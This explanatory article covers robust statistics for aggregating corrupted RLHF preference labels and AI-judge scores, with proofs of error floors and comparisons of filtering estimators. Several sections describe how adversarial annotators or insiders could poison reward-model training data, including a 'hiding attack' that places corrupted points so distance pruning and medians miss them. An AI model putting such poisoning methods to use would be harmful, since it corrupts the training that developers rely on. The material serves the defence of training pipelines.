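# Robust aggregation of corrupted human feedback: contamination limits and filtering methods

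## Human preference data, averages and corruption

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mostly for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. A developer collects thousands of these judgements, fits a second model to them, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Some judgements may be bad because an annotator clicked through without reading, or because a group agreed in advance to push the model in some direction. Robust aggregation is the part of statistics that studies how closely one can estimate the average of the honest data without knowing which data are honest.

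### How comparisons become a reward model

A preference label records which of two responses a person preferred. Usually, an annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes variants: five-point scales that allow a tie, an eight-point scale that doesn't, ratings of a single response from 1 to 5, and the thumbs-up button in a chat product. Most developers train on the comparisons, and they often keep only the winner, not the strength of the preference.

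Little of this data is public. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, is one of the larger open collections, with 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people scored each pair of responses from −3 to 3, with no zero, or marked that neither response was valid. The team kept the three scores that agreed most, dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than 2, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number.

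This procedure is already an improvised robust estimator. Suppose two honest annotators give a pair a 1, a slight preference for the second response, and a hostile one gives it a −1. The average is 1/3, which rounds to 0, and the team does not train reward models on ties. The attacker can therefore remove the comparison but can't reverse it. Marking the pair "neither valid" is an easier way to remove it, because the team dropped every comparison that even one annotator marked that way. In principle, any annotator could remove every pair they saw.

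The model that developers fit to these labels, the reward model, gives each response a score. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of about 0.41 gives 60%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. To fit the scores, a developer adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice in each comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. People don't really have one score in mind for each response, and the same work treats the formula as a local approximation to a more complicated process.

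Human preference data is averaged at several stages. When many people judge the same pair, the share who voted for A is an average of ones and zeros, and a mean rating is an average of scores. Training also uses an average. Each comparison produces a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters, and the parameters are updated using the average gradient. Under Bradley–Terry, each comparison enters that average with weight 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. If the model already gives A a 90% chance, an honest vote for A gets a weight of 0.1 and a flipped label gets 0.9, so a wrong label on an easy pair like this counts nine times as much as a right one.

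*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats the whole process as an implicit election. The review reports that common training objectives amount to voting rules, most notably the Borda count, in which an option earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. If that is right, developers who pool labels have to worry about ballot stuffing, as in any other vote.

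### Mean, covariance and error

A gradient is a vector, or list of numbers, so the theory needs averages and spreads for vectors. The mean of a set of vectors is the vector of their coordinate averages, which lies at the centre of the points they represent.

Spread is less simple, because a cloud of points can be wide in one direction and narrow in another. The variance in direction v, where v is a vector of length 1, is the ordinary variance of the numbers obtained by projecting every point onto the line through v. It equals vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries are covariances, which measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. For example, if annotators rate responses for helpfulness and politeness, each with variance 1, and the covariance between the two is 0.8, then the variance is 1.8 in the direction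 where both ratings rise equally and 0.2 in the direction where one rises as the other falls by the same amount. The variances of the two separate ratings are not enough to determine either number. Honest data have bounded covariance, with bound σ², if their variance is at most σ² in every direction.

Error is usually measured as the Euclidean distance between the estimated mean and the true mean. With n clean data points in d dimensions and variance at most 1 in every direction, the plain average has an error of order √(d/n). No other estimator beats this by more than a constant factor (Kamath, 2024, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*), so there is no reason to use a more complicated method when the data is clean.

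### Noise, disagreement and attack

Three different things can make a label differ from what a developer hoped for, and it is easy to lump them together.

Random noise is the mildest form of corruption. If 60% of attentive raters prefer A, and one rater in ten tosses a coin instead of reading, the expected share for A falls to 59%. Coin-tossers pull the expected share towards 50% but can't push it past. Repeated judging helps a lot, as long as the mistakes are independent. If all honest raters agree on a pair and each vote has a 5% chance of being flipped, the majority of three votes is wrong only 0.7% of the time.

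*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference data aren't ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, because reasonable annotators may differ. If 60% prefer A, the other 40% haven't made a mistake. But disagreement and carelessness can look the same in the data. Wang and colleagues say that, for the comparisons they dropped, either the task was too subjective or the annotators had missed something. The company that supplies the annotators may also matter. In their data, the scores from one vendor's annotators clustered near −2 and 2, while those from another vendor's, who judged the multilingual prompts, clustered near 0. The team could not tell whether the vendors' training or the difficulty of the prompts explained the gap.

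Adversarial corruption differs from noise because the attacker chooses where the errors go. In the majority-of-three example, an attacker who controls the same 5% of votes can place two on each pair he wants to flip and none where he would be outvoted. This reverses 7.5% of the comparisons, about ten times as many as the same number of random errors would.

No robust method corrects a bias that honest annotators share, such as a preference for long or confident answers. The honest average contains that bias, so even a perfect robust estimator will reproduce it.

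### What the adversary may see and do

A theorem about corruption must specify what the adversary can do. All the standard models have a parameter ε, the fraction of the data that is corrupted, but they differ in what the adversary knows and whether he can remove honest data as well as add his own.

The oldest model is Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964. The data come from a mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the honest distribution and Q is any distribution the adversary chooses. The adversary may know P and the statistician's method, but must choose Q before any data exist and can only add bad points. For example, each task on a crowdsourcing platform might have a probability ε of going to one of the adversary's workers, so the number of bad points is random. With 1,000 labels and ε = 5%, the expected number is 50, but 40 or 60 would not be unusual,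 and *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that the model sets no cap on that number.

Total-variation contamination lets the adversary replace P with any distribution within total variation distance ε of it, so no event's probability changes by more than ε. The adversary still can't see the actual sample, but can make some honest points rarer as well as add new ones. For example, an attacker might drive away some of the raters who favour A. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, note that this model is strictly stronger than Huber's.

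In strong contamination, the adversary inspects all n honest points, then chooses up to εn of them to replace with arbitrary points. This model fits an insider who can edit the finished label file. It seems too pessimistic for an ordinary annotator, who sees only their own tasks. Theorists still favor it because a guarantee against the strong adversary also covers weaker ones, with a small allowance for the random number of bad points.

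*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves, within a framework that covers both kinds, that an adversary who sees the data before corrupting it is equivalent to one who does not. But *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) finds sharp separations between the two for testing a mean. Both results can be true, since a better-informed adversary may force the statistician to collect more data without making the task impossible.

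Papers do not always use the names of contamination models in their standard sense. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) calls its assumption a Huber model, but its attacker inspects the dataset and then modifies up to a share ε of the comparisons, which is strong contamination. The attacker may flip the recorded preference, alter the material that the annotator compared, or both.

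### A share of labels or a share of people

ε usually denotes the fraction of corrupted data points. For human feedback, it could equally denote the fraction of corrupted annotators, and the two fractions can differ widely.

The NVIDIA dataset has three retained scores for each of 40,476 comparisons, which makes about 121,000 labels, or roughly 19 per annotator. An attacker who controls 1% of the annotators, or 64 people, controls 1% of the labels if those people do an average amount of work. If they work ten times as fast as everyone else, which paid attackers might well do, the attacker controls about 10%. Conversely, one careless label from every annotator would corrupt 100% of the annotators but only about 5% of the labels.

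A claim that a method tolerates 5% corruption means little unless we know whether that is 5% of labels or 5% of annotators. The defences also differ, because a single odd label is hard to tell from an honest minority opinion, while all of one annotator's labels together may show a pattern.

### One vote share, one rating, one long vector

Suppose 1,000 raters compare two responses and 600 of them prefer A. A strong adversary with ε = 5% may replace 50 votes. At worst, he turns 50 votes for A into votes for B, which leaves A with 550, or 55%. Each replaced vote changes A's total by at most one, so replacing εn of n votes changes A's share by at most ε. A Huber adversary does less damage because he can't remove votes for A. If exactly 5% of the votes are his, the other 950 split 60 to 40 and A still gets 57%.

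A keeps its majority in both cases, but the strong adversary would have overturned a lead of 52 to 48. Adding raters reduces the random error in the share, from about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 raters to 0.05 points with a million, but the adversary can still shift the share by five points.

The damage to the reward model depends on the original vote share. Bradley–Terry fitted to this one pair gives a reward gap of 0.41 at 60% and 0.20 at 55%, so losing five points of vote share halves the gap. Near unanimity, the same loss causes a larger absolute drop, from 4.6 at 99% to 2.8 at 94%. This is one reason Mandal and colleagues assume that preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

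All of this relies on each vote being a zero or a one. Other data has no upper limit, such as the seconds a user spends reading a response, which some products record as a stand-in for approval. If 1,000 readings average 60 seconds, changing one of them from 60 to 1,000,060 raises the mean to 1,060. A large enough entry can move the mean by any amount. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest corrupted share of the data that can make its error arbitrarily large, and for the mean of n readings it is 1/n.

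Bounding the values limits how far corruption can move the mean of a single number. Readings can be capped at ten minutes, or ratings can be collected on a 1-to-5 scale, where 5% corruption moves the mean by at most 0.2. Bounding each coordinate is not enough for a vector with thousands or millions of coordinates, such as a gradient. If each coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and an adversary shifts every coordinate's average by 0.05, each shift is small, as in the vote-share example, but the Euclidean error is 0.05 × √d, where d is the number of coordinates. This error is 5 when d is 10,000, while the honest points have a standard deviation of at most 0.5 in any direction if their coordinates are independent. Capping each coordinate does not reduce the error, because every value is already within the limits. The question is whether any estimator can hold the total error to a level that depends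 on the corrupted fraction ε and the spread of the honest data, however long the vector is.

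## The smallest error any estimator can guarantee

If there are enough honest data and their variance is at most σ² in every direction, an estimator can keep the total error within a small multiple of σ√ε, however long the vector is. No estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor, and both results have short proofs.

### Two distributions that an adversary can make identical

In the reading-time example, suppose there are two possibilities. Either everyone reads for exactly 60 seconds, so the mean is 60, or 99% of people read for 60 seconds and 1% read for 660, so the mean is 66. If an adversary changes 1% of the readings to 660 in the first case, the developer sees the same data as in the second case without tampering. An estimate of 60 might then be 6 seconds too low, an estimate of 66 might be 6 seconds too high, and an estimate of 63 is wrong by 3 seconds either way.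 So no estimator can guarantee an error below 3 seconds, even if the developer knows that these are the only two possibilities.

The general proof uses the same pair, shifted so that the usual value is 0. The constant distribution is always 0, and the spiked distribution equals σ/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The spiked distribution has mean ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε and variance σ² − σ²ε = σ²(1 − ε), which is within the allowed σ². A Huber adversary who puts all the corrupted points at σ/√ε turns the constant distribution into the spiked one. The estimator's output therefore has the same distribution whether the data are corrupted draws from the constant distribution or clean draws from the spiked one. The two means are σ√ε apart, so any output is at least σ√ε/2 from one of them. For at least one of the two distributions, the estimator is off by σ√ε/2 or more at least half the time.

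With ε = 1%, the rare value is 10σ and the unavoidable error is 0.05σ. With ε = 4%, the rare value is 5σ and the unavoidable error is 0.1σ. In the reading-time example, σ is 60 seconds, so the unavoidable error rises from 3 seconds to 6. Because this error grows with the square root of ε, removing half of the corruption from a dataset lowers it by only 29%.

Strong contamination needs a little more care because the adversary can change at most εn points, while the number of spikes in an honest sample is random. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, handle this by having the adversary attack a tail that honest points reach with probability ε/2, half the fraction he may change. With 10,000 readings and ε = 1%, the tail contains about 50 readings on average and he may change 100, so he can almost always change every reading in it. This weakens the bound by only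 a constant factor. They also prove that in one dimension, the adversary can do little better than flatten one tail in this way or leave the data alone.

A strong adversary can do more damage than a Huber adversary by tampering with the data whichever distribution is true. Let the spike have probability 2ε and height σ/√(2ε). The adversary adds half the spikes that the spiked distribution would produce if the data come from the constant distribution, and removes half the spikes if they come from the spiked one. The two datasets again look alike, up to random fluctuations that matter little in a large sample, but the means are σ√(2ε) apart. This raises the lower bound on the error to about 0.71σ√ε, which is 0.07σ at 1% contamination and 0.14σ at 4%.

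As with vote shares, more data does not help, because the number of adversarial points grows with the sample. A larger sample gives the developer a more precise estimate of a mixture already known to be 99% one value and 1% another, but it doesn't show which explanation of that mixture is right. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that, in general, no estimator is consistent under contamination, meaning that no estimator's error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The smallest error an estimator can guarantee falls only if the corrupted share or the spread of the honest data is smaller.

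### Deleting a few points cannot move the mean far

*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) presents the idea behind the matching upper bound as a game. Alice adds bad points to a dataset, and Bob has to estimate the mean of the original points without knowing which points she added. Bob can succeed if the original set is resilient, meaning that deleting a small share of its points never moves its mean far. Formally, a set is (ρ, ε)-resilient around μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of its points has a mean within distance ρ of μ.

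Bounded covariance implies resilience. Steinhardt and colleagues give ρ as a constant times σ√ε, and a few lines of algebra give the exact constant. Take a set with mean 0 and variance at most σ² in every direction, and delete a share ε of it. Suppose the mean of the remaining points is at distance r from 0. Project every point onto the direction in which the mean moved. The remaining points now average r. The whole set averages 0, so the deleted points must average −r(1 − ε)/ε. The average square of any group of numbers is at least the square of its average, so the variance in this direction is at least

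(1 − ε)r² + ε × (r(1 − ε)/ε)² = r²(1 − ε)/ε.

This can't exceed σ², so

r ≤ σ√(ε/(1 − ε)).

The limit is 0.1005σ for ε = 1% and 0.204σ for ε = 4%. It does not depend on the number of coordinates, because the proof uses only the direction in which the mean moved. The constant cannot be improved, because deleting all the spikes from the spiked distribution moves its mean by exactly the limit for its variance.

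### Why any large subset with small covariance will do

Suppose a strong adversary has replaced εn of n honest points, and we find a subset of (1 − ε)n points whose variance is small in every direction. At most εn points in this subset are corrupted, so at least (1 − 2ε)n are honest. We call these honest points the overlap.

The adversary removed up to εn of the original honest points and the search discarded up to εn more, so the overlap is the original honest data with a share of at most 2ε deleted. It is also the subset with at most εn points deleted. By the deletion bound, the mean of the overlap is close to both the honest mean and the subset's mean, so those two means are close to each other. This is the pigeonhole argument of Steinhardt and colleagues, applied to sets with small covariance.

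A suitable subset always exists, because the untouched honest points form one. Deleting a share ε of the honest data can raise the variance by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε), so the search can accept any subset with variance up to σ²/(1 − ε). The distance between the subset's mean and the honest mean is then at most

σ√(2ε/(1 − 2ε)) + σ√(ε/((1 − ε)(1 − 2ε))).

When ε = 1%, this upper bound is 0.24σ and the lower bound is 0.07σ. When ε = 4%, they are 0.51σ and 0.14σ. Both bounds scale as √ε, and they differ by a factor of about 3.5.

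Bob doesn't have to work out which points are fake. Any such subset is good enough, even one that still has plenty of fake points, because corrupted points can't move the mean much without also inflating the variance. If 1% of the readings are 1,000 seconds too high, they shift the mean by 10 seconds and add about 9,900 to the variance, while the variance of the honest readings is only 3,600. If they are 100 seconds too high, they add only about 99 to the variance and may well stay in the subset, but they shift the mean by only one second.

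The statistician doesn't need to know σ either. He can take the subset whose largest variance is smallest, which does at least as well as the untouched honest points. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) describes many recent methods as approximate solutions to a softer version of this problem, in which the statistician reduces the weights of suspicious points instead of deleting them.

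The argument doesn't give Bob a way to find the subset. Trying every way to discard 10 points out of 1,000 means checking about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets. Filtering avoids this search and still gets an error of order σ√ε.

### Better floors under stronger assumptions

No estimator can guarantee a bounded error without some assumption about the honest data. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of a family of distributions on the line. Each distribution has a mean x and takes the value x with probability ε, and no other single value has positive probability. With clean data, the first number to appear twice is the mean. An adversary who moves those repeated points erases all information about the mean and can make the error arbitrarily large.

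The smallest guaranteed error depends on how far the most extreme honest points lie from the mean. Along any given direction, deleting a share ε of the data moves the mean by ε/(1 − ε) times the deleted points' average distance from it. If we know only the variance, the most extreme 1% may lie almost 10σ from the mean on average. In a normal distribution, the top 1% averages 2.7σ above the mean, so deleting it moves the mean much less.

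Bounds on higher moments limit the tail in the same way. Suppose that, in every direction, the k-th power of the distance from the mean averages at most νᵏ. If the most extreme fraction ε of points has average distance t, those points contribute at least εtᵏ to that average, so t is at most ν/ε^(1/k). Multiplying by ε gives a shift of order νε^(1−1/k), which is the √ε floor again for k = 2 and ε^(3/4) for k = 4. Sub-Gaussian data have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, up to a constant scale. Their most extreme fraction ε lies around √log(1/ε) standard deviations from the mean, so the floor is ε√log(1/ε). A vote recorded as 0 or 1 is never more than 1 away from the mean, which is why the adversary could shift the vote share only by ε.

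The smallest error an estimator can guarantee is even lower for Gaussian data, because the statistician knows the exact shape of the distribution and would notice a missing tail. The adversary has to make one Gaussian look like another. Diakonikolas and Kane show that mixing noise into two Gaussians whose means differ by order ε can make the resulting mixtures identical. With variance 1 and small ε, the means can be about 2.5ε apart, so no estimator can guarantee an error below about 1.25ε. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) gives the optimal Gaussian error, up to constants, for every corrupted share below one half.

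The table below leaves out constants. The row for four moments is in units of ν, and the others are in units of σ.

| Assumption about the honest data | Order of the floor | ε = 1% | ε = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, same known variance in every direction | ε | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Sub-Gaussian tails | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| Four bounded moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.089 |
| Bounded variance | √ε | 0.100 | 0.200 |

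At 1% corruption, the Gaussian assumption lowers the smallest guaranteed error by a factor of about ten. But a developer rarely has grounds to believe that a reward model's gradients are Gaussian, so √ε seems the safer figure for planning. If the variance is infinite, the √ε figure doesn't apply either.

### Can a fast algorithm reach the lower floors?

When the data have bounded variance, efficient algorithms match the √ε floor up to a constant factor. When higher moments are also bounded, the floor is lower, and efficient algorithms mostly have not matched it so far. In principle, the subset argument carries over, since the mean of a large subset with small fourth moments in every direction would have an error of order ε^(3/4). But it is hard to check whether a candidate subset has this property. A computer can quickly find the direction of largest variance, because it is an eigenvector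 of the covariance matrix. For general data, nobody knows an efficient way to find the largest fourth moment over all directions, even to within a constant factor.

As a result, according to Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), efficient algorithms had only achieved an error of order √ε or ε^(1−1/k)√d, whichever is smaller. The second bound comes from estimating each coordinate separately and is useless when d is large. *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm* gives the first efficient algorithm to beat both bounds for some range of ε. With four bounded moments, its error is of order ε^(3/4)d^(1/8), which improves on √ε when ε is below 1/√d, or 1% for 10,000 coordinates. For the same d and ε = 0.1%, the new error is 0.018, compared with 0.032 for √ε and a floor of 0.0056, ignoring constants. The required sample size is a power of d whose exponent grows with k,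 and even d² would be 100 million points here. The algorithm is a theoretical advance, but it seems unlikely to be run on preference data soon.

Estimating the mean is easier if the statistician knows the covariance of the honest data, or knows that its variance is the same in every direction. A small excess of variance in one direction is then suspicious. Without that knowledge, the excess might only mean that honest people disagree more in that direction. With k bounded moments, deleting a share ε of honest points changes the variance by an amount of order ε^(1−2/k). A corrupted group at distance L adds about εL², so it is noticeable unless L is at most of order ε^(−1/k), and at that distance it shifts the mean by only about ε^(1−1/k). Oliveira and colleagues prove that several simple reweighting methods achieve this minimum error rate without knowing k or the moment bound. When the covariance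 is unknown and the variance differs between directions, their guarantee weakens to an error of order √ε.

Sum-of-squares algorithms are another exception. They work when the moment bound can be proved by writing the gap between the bound and the actual moment as a sum of squared polynomials. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) proves that every sub-Gaussian distribution has such proofs, although researchers had speculated that some did not. But the algorithms again need amounts of data and computing time that grow as large powers of d.

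Some evidence suggests that these difficulties are permanent. Oliveira and colleagues cite lower bounds suggesting that no efficient "statistical query" algorithm can beat √ε in general with a number of samples that grows more slowly than d². Such an algorithm can only query averages over the data, and the answers may contain small adversarial errors. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, warn that such bounds can be too pessimistic. For recovering a hidden signal of length p from noisy four-dimensional arrays, the bounds imply a need for at least p³ samples, yet an ordinary eigenvalue method succeeds with about p². These bounds therefore deserve some weight, but they don't prove that no fast algorithm exists.

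Requiring an efficient algorithm appears to increase the error less for Gaussian data. Kamath reports similar evidence that efficient algorithms can only achieve an error of ε√log(1/ε) instead of ε, a factor of about 2.1 at 1% corruption.

### How much data it takes to reach the floor

Ordinary sampling error comes on top of the damage from corruption. Lugosi and Mendelson construct an estimator that, with probability at least 1 − δ, has an error of at most a constant times

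√(Tr(Σ)/n) + √(λ log(1/δ)/n) + √(λε),

where λ is the largest variance in any direction and Tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the coordinates. The third term is the corruption floor. The second is the price of confidence, and it is usually small: with a million points and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it is 0.0037σ. Their estimator takes time exponential in d, so it settles how much data is necessary without providing a practical method.

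The first term usually determines how much data one needs. If the variance is σ² in every direction, this term equals σ√(d/n), which falls to the corruption term σ√ε when n = d/ε. With 10,000 coordinates, that takes a million points at ε = 1% and 250,000 at ε = 4%. Fewer points are needed at 4% only because the error floor is higher. Reaching the Gaussian floor takes about d/ε² points, or 100 million at ε = 1%.

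NVIDIA's open dataset of 40,476 comparisons would be large enough to reach the error floor at 1% corruption for a vector of about 400 numbers. With 4,000 numbers, the sampling term would be 0.31σ and the corruption term 0.1σ, so collecting more honest comparisons would still reduce the error.

The deletion bound applies to the points in the sample, and a few extreme but honest points can raise the sample's variance well above that of the distribution. Steinhardt and colleagues count such points as bad data, and show that a sample of about d points is enough to contain a large subset with bounded variance. Their general bound for the mean required d^1.5/ε + d/ε² samples, or 200 million in the example with 10,000 coordinates and ε = 1%, and they suspected that its dependence on d was too pessimistic. For bounded variance, a later bound from Lugosi and Mendelson reduces this to a million.

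Even d/ε can overstate the number of samples needed, because that number depends on Tr(Σ)/λ rather than d. Suppose the honest data have variance 1 in one direction and 0.001 in each of the other 9,999. The trace is then about 11, so at ε = 1% the sampling term reaches the corruption floor with roughly 1,100 points instead of a million.

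## Why medians and simple trimming lose accuracy in many dimensions

The obvious defences against bad data are to discard points far from the rest or to take a median instead of a mean. Both work well for a single number. For a vector of d numbers, the fast versions of these methods may be wrong by about εσ√d. This error grows with d, although the smallest error any estimator can guarantee does not.

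### How outliers hide

Suppose the honest data are Gaussian in d dimensions, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A point's squared distance from the mean is the sum of d squared deviations, each of which averages σ², so a typical point lies about σ√d from the mean. These distances have a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ. Almost every honest point therefore lies between 8σ and 12σ from the mean in 100 dimensions, and between 62σ and 66σ in 4,096 dimensions.

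Now an adversary places a share ε of the data at distance σ√d, all in the same direction. Each corrupted point is at an ordinary distance, but together they move the average by εσ√d:

| Corrupted share | d = 100 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10σ | 0.64σ |
| 5% | 0.50σ | 3.2σ |

For honest data with bounded variance, the error floor at 1% corruption is of order 0.1σ. The attack adds little error beyond this in 100 dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions it causes an error over six times the floor. In general, the error from the attack exceeds the √ε floor once d exceeds 1/ε.

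The adversary could make his points harder to detect by scattering them in random directions, still at distance σ√d. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that it may then be impossible to tell them from honest points, but that this hardly matters because their effects mostly cancel. With a million points in 4,096 dimensions, 10,000 scattered fakes move the average by about 0.006σ, a hundredth of the shift they cause when all placed in the same direction. A good method can ignore fakes that cancel out, but it must detect a group that shifts the average in one direction. Distance alone can't reveal such a group because it contains no information about direction.

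### Pruning by distance

Distance pruning starts from a rough centre, deletes every point beyond a cutoff distance from it and averages the rest. Its running time is proportional to nd, and it removes a point a million σ away. But a cutoff much below σ√d would delete most of the honest data, and the adversary can place points just inside any usable cutoff. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) note in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* that the mean can still be off by order ε√d after the obvious outliers are removed.

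Trimming a fixed share of the points doesn't help either. If the statistician deletes the farthest 1% in 4,096 dimensions, the adversary can place his points 63σ from the centre instead of 64σ. They are then closer to the centre than about nine in ten honest points, so the trimming removes only honest data.

Pruning does even worse when we know only a variance bound, because up to 1% of honest points may then lie at distances beyond 10σ√d. A cutoff guaranteed to keep 99% of honest points must be that high, which is 640σ in 4,096 dimensions. If 1% of the data is corrupted and lies just inside the cutoff, it can move the average by about 6.4σ.

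### The median of each coordinate

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of the first coordinate, then of the second, and so on. Computing it also takes time roughly proportional to nd. For Gaussian data, each coordinate has an error of order εσ, however far away the adversary puts his points. But d errors of that size combine into a Euclidean error of order εσ√d.

The hiding attack achieves this if the adversary places every corrupted point σ above the mean in every coordinate. With 1% corruption, each median rises by about 0.0127σ. The total error is 0.13σ in 100 dimensions and 0.81σ in 4,096, which is slightly worse than the plain mean. If the adversary instead placed all the corrupted points along one coordinate axis, only that coordinate's median would move, and the total error would be about 0.013σ. The axes of a gradient or a learned feature vector are fairly arbitrary,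 so it would be unwise to assume that the corruption lies along one of them.

The median is also a reliable estimate of the mean only if the honest data are roughly symmetric. If 60% of annotators vote for A and a developer records votes for A as 1 and other votes as 0, the mean is 0.6 but the median is 1, even with no corruption.

### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total Euclidean distance to the data. There is no general formula for it in two or more dimensions, but a short procedure, the Weiszfeld iteration, finds it:

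1. Start at the ordinary mean.
2. Give each data point a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate, with a small minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero.
3. Move the estimate to the weighted mean, and repeat until it stops moving.

Each round costs about nd operations, and the number of rounds usually grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

For example, three judges rate a response for helpfulness and politeness from 0 to 6. Two honest judges give (2, 2) and (4, 4), and a hostile one gives (0, 6). The mean and the coordinate-wise median are both (2, 4). If we compute the geometric median iteratively from that point, the honest scores are at distance 2 and the hostile one is at 2.83, so the first round gives the hostile score less weight and moves the estimate to (2.22, 3.78). Further rounds settle at (2.42, 3.58). If the right answer is (3, 3), the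 geometric median reduces the error from 1.41 to 0.82.

This advantage disappears in many dimensions. Every data point pulls on the geometric median with the same force, whatever its distance, and the estimate settles where the pulls cancel. In 4,096 dimensions, the honest points lie about 64σ away in directions nearly perpendicular to the adversary's. If the estimate moves a distance r towards the corrupted points, each honest point pulls it back with only about r/(64σ) of its force, while each corrupted point pulls with full force. With 1% corruption, the forces balance at r ≈ 0.65σ, almost exactly the error of the plain mean under the same attack. Unlike the mean, the geometric median stays there if the adversary moves his points a million times farther out. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues cite a proof that an error of order ε√d is unavoidable for this estimator, even with plenty of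 Gaussian data.

### The Tukey median

The Tukey median avoids the √d factor in the error by checking every direction. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane (a flat cut through the space) through that point. The Tukey median is the deepest point, which in one dimension is the ordinary median.

Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) bound the Tukey median's error in *When does the Tukey Median work?*. The mean of a Gaussian has depth 1/2. An adversary who changes probabilities by at most ε can lower that depth by at most ε, so the deepest point in the corrupted data has depth at least 1/2 − ε. Undoing the corruption lowers that point's depth by at most another ε, so its depth in the honest data is at least 1/2 − 2ε. At ε = 1% this bound is 0.48, and every point with at least that depth lies within 0.05σ of the mean, whether the data have 100 or 4,096 dimensions.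 Sampling error adds to this, and in 4,096 dimensions it takes on the order of 41 million points to reduce it to a similar size.

Computing the Tukey median is NP-hard in general, and the best known algorithms take time exponential in d. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related estimator that checks a grid of directions, but the number of directions also grows exponentially; if d is 100, even 2^d directions would be about 10³⁰. Diakonikolas and Kane also say that the known approximations to the Tukey median become less accurate as d grows.

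The errors below are for Gaussian honest data with 1% corruption and exclude sampling error. They are upper bounds for the Tukey median and the errors under the hiding attack for the other methods.

| Estimator | d = 100 | d = 4,096 | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean after distance pruning | 0.10σ | 0.64σ | about nd |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.13σ | 0.81σ | about nd |
| Geometric median | 0.10σ | 0.65σ | about nd per round |
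| Tukey median | 0.05σ | 0.05σ | exponential in d |

According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, the older statistics literature generally had no estimator that was both efficient to compute and accurate in high dimensions.

### A panel of AI judges

A √d penalty may be acceptable when the vectors are short. For example, developers often use language models instead of people to score responses on a few attributes, and some average several models' scores to dilute each model's faults. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces that average with the geometric median.

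They collected scores from 13 judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, and used panels of three for their main results. The error fell sharply as the panel grew from one judge to three, and a fourth made little difference. Two of their three benchmarks have human labels: HelpSteer 2, with 1,000 responses scored from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and 100 multilingual comparisons from HelpSteer 3. The labels in the third, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4. HelpSteer 3 has a single preference score, so the geometric median there is just the middle of the three judges' scores.

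The team introduced synthetic corruption at rates from 0% to 50%, replacing individual judges' scores with all zeros, the correct scores flipped to the other end of the scale, a random mix of minimum and maximum scores, or the correct scores plus 10 and very heavy-tailed noise.

The heavy-tailed attack gives the most dramatic result. On HelpSteer 2 at 40% corruption, the root-mean-square error was about 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median. An estimate within the 0-to-4 scale cannot be off by 9.2, even counting all five attributes together, so both outputs are useless. Clipping the scores to the scale before aggregating them would have stopped this attack.

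The attack that uses a random mix of extremes is a fairer test. At 30% corruption on HelpSteer 2, a panel of judges with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The largest single judge, with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55, but 30% of its scores were also corrupted, and there were no other judges' scores to offset them. The coordinate-wise median did about as well as the geometric median on the other three attacks but worse on this one.

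With all-zero or flipped scores, the mean and the geometric median differed by up to 0.3. Acharya and colleagues call this negligible, but it's about as large as the gain of 0.27 in the previous test. A simple example suggests why the geometric median has no clear advantage here. Suppose honest judges all give the correct score of 3, and failed judges give 0. If one of three judges fails, the mean is off by 1 and the median is correct. If two fail, the mean is off by 2 and the median by 3. When judges fail independently 30% of the time, at least two of three fail on 22% of responses, and the root-mean-square error is 1.2 for the mean and 1.4 for the median. The median has the smaller error only if the failure rate is below one in six.

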